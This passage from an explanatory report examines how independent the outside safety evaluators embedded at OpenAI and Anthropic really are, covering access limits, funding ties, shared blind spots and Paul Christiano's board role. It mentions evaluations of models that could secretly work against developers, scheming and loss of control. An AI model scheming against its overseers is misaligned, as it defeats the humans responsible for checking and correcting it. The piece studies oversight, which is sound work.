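| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, with six staff for four months | Prior approval for which employees they talk to |
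| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The OpenAI arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show who influenced whom before a decision. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether the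 company follows its own safety rules.

The announced terms cover access and publication but do not give outsiders a vote on launches. Most of the work at OpenAI concerns how models behave during training and internal use, which is more relevant to safeguards than to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Outsiders will therefore contribute to a launch decision mainly by giving new evidence to the people who vote, if it arrives in time.

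### How independent the outsiders are

An outsider who reads only the lab's evidence is no better than another insider. If such a person agreed with the nine unanimous reviewers in the 80/20 example, the odds that they were right would rise from about 13 to 1 to 15 to 1. With separate evidence, the odds would rise to 31 to 1. Access is therefore more important than where an evaluator's salary comes from. Apollo can run its own tests on unreleased models, and Transluce will examine the tests themselves, which is where a shared mistake could reach every reviewer at once. But what they can examine depends on OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

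The terms also restrict what evaluators can learn from staff. Apollo may not publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, staff who saw this may be less willing to tell an assessor about a flaw in a test.

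Some evaluators have also worked with the labs before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint projects with OpenAI, including one that tested OpenAI's training methods against scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). That experience makes Apollo better at the job, but it may also have taught Apollo's staff to look for the same signs of trouble as OpenAI's. METR has worked with most of the leading developers, and it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. A single evaluator can compare the companies, but a blind spot in its methods would affect its reports on all four. Negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and might make evaluators' errors less correlated, but few groups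 can do the work.

Money can also tie evaluators to a lab. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Anthropic has named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The experiments in which auditors and forensic experts leaned towards whoever had hired them support this argument.

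Outsiders sometimes disagree with labs in public. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and accepting the conclusion while rejecting the argument shows that it judged the evidence for itself. Seven weeks later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, so readers can't tell what METR would have written without that condition.

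Thorough outside investigations also take time that labs rarely allow. After the Hugging Face incident, the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. If a lab's own reviewers rely on similar agents, the outside report may repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes.

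### A new member of the board's safety committee

OpenAI has also added a partial outsider to its oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, confirms reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and will serve on its Safety and Security Committee, which can review launch decisions. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, advises the US government on technology, and will be a non-voting observer on the board of the company's commercial arm.

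Christiano's background overlaps with those of the people he will oversee and the outside evaluators. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded after leaving OpenAI. If he and METR both accept a verdict, a chair should not count them as two independent opinions.

On the other hand, his starting point differs from what a lab's incentives encourage. In his statement, he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A cautious member can offset colleagues who lean towards release. But he will mostly read reports by OpenAI's staff, so he is better placed to notice when they have interpreted a result too generously than when the result itself is wrong.
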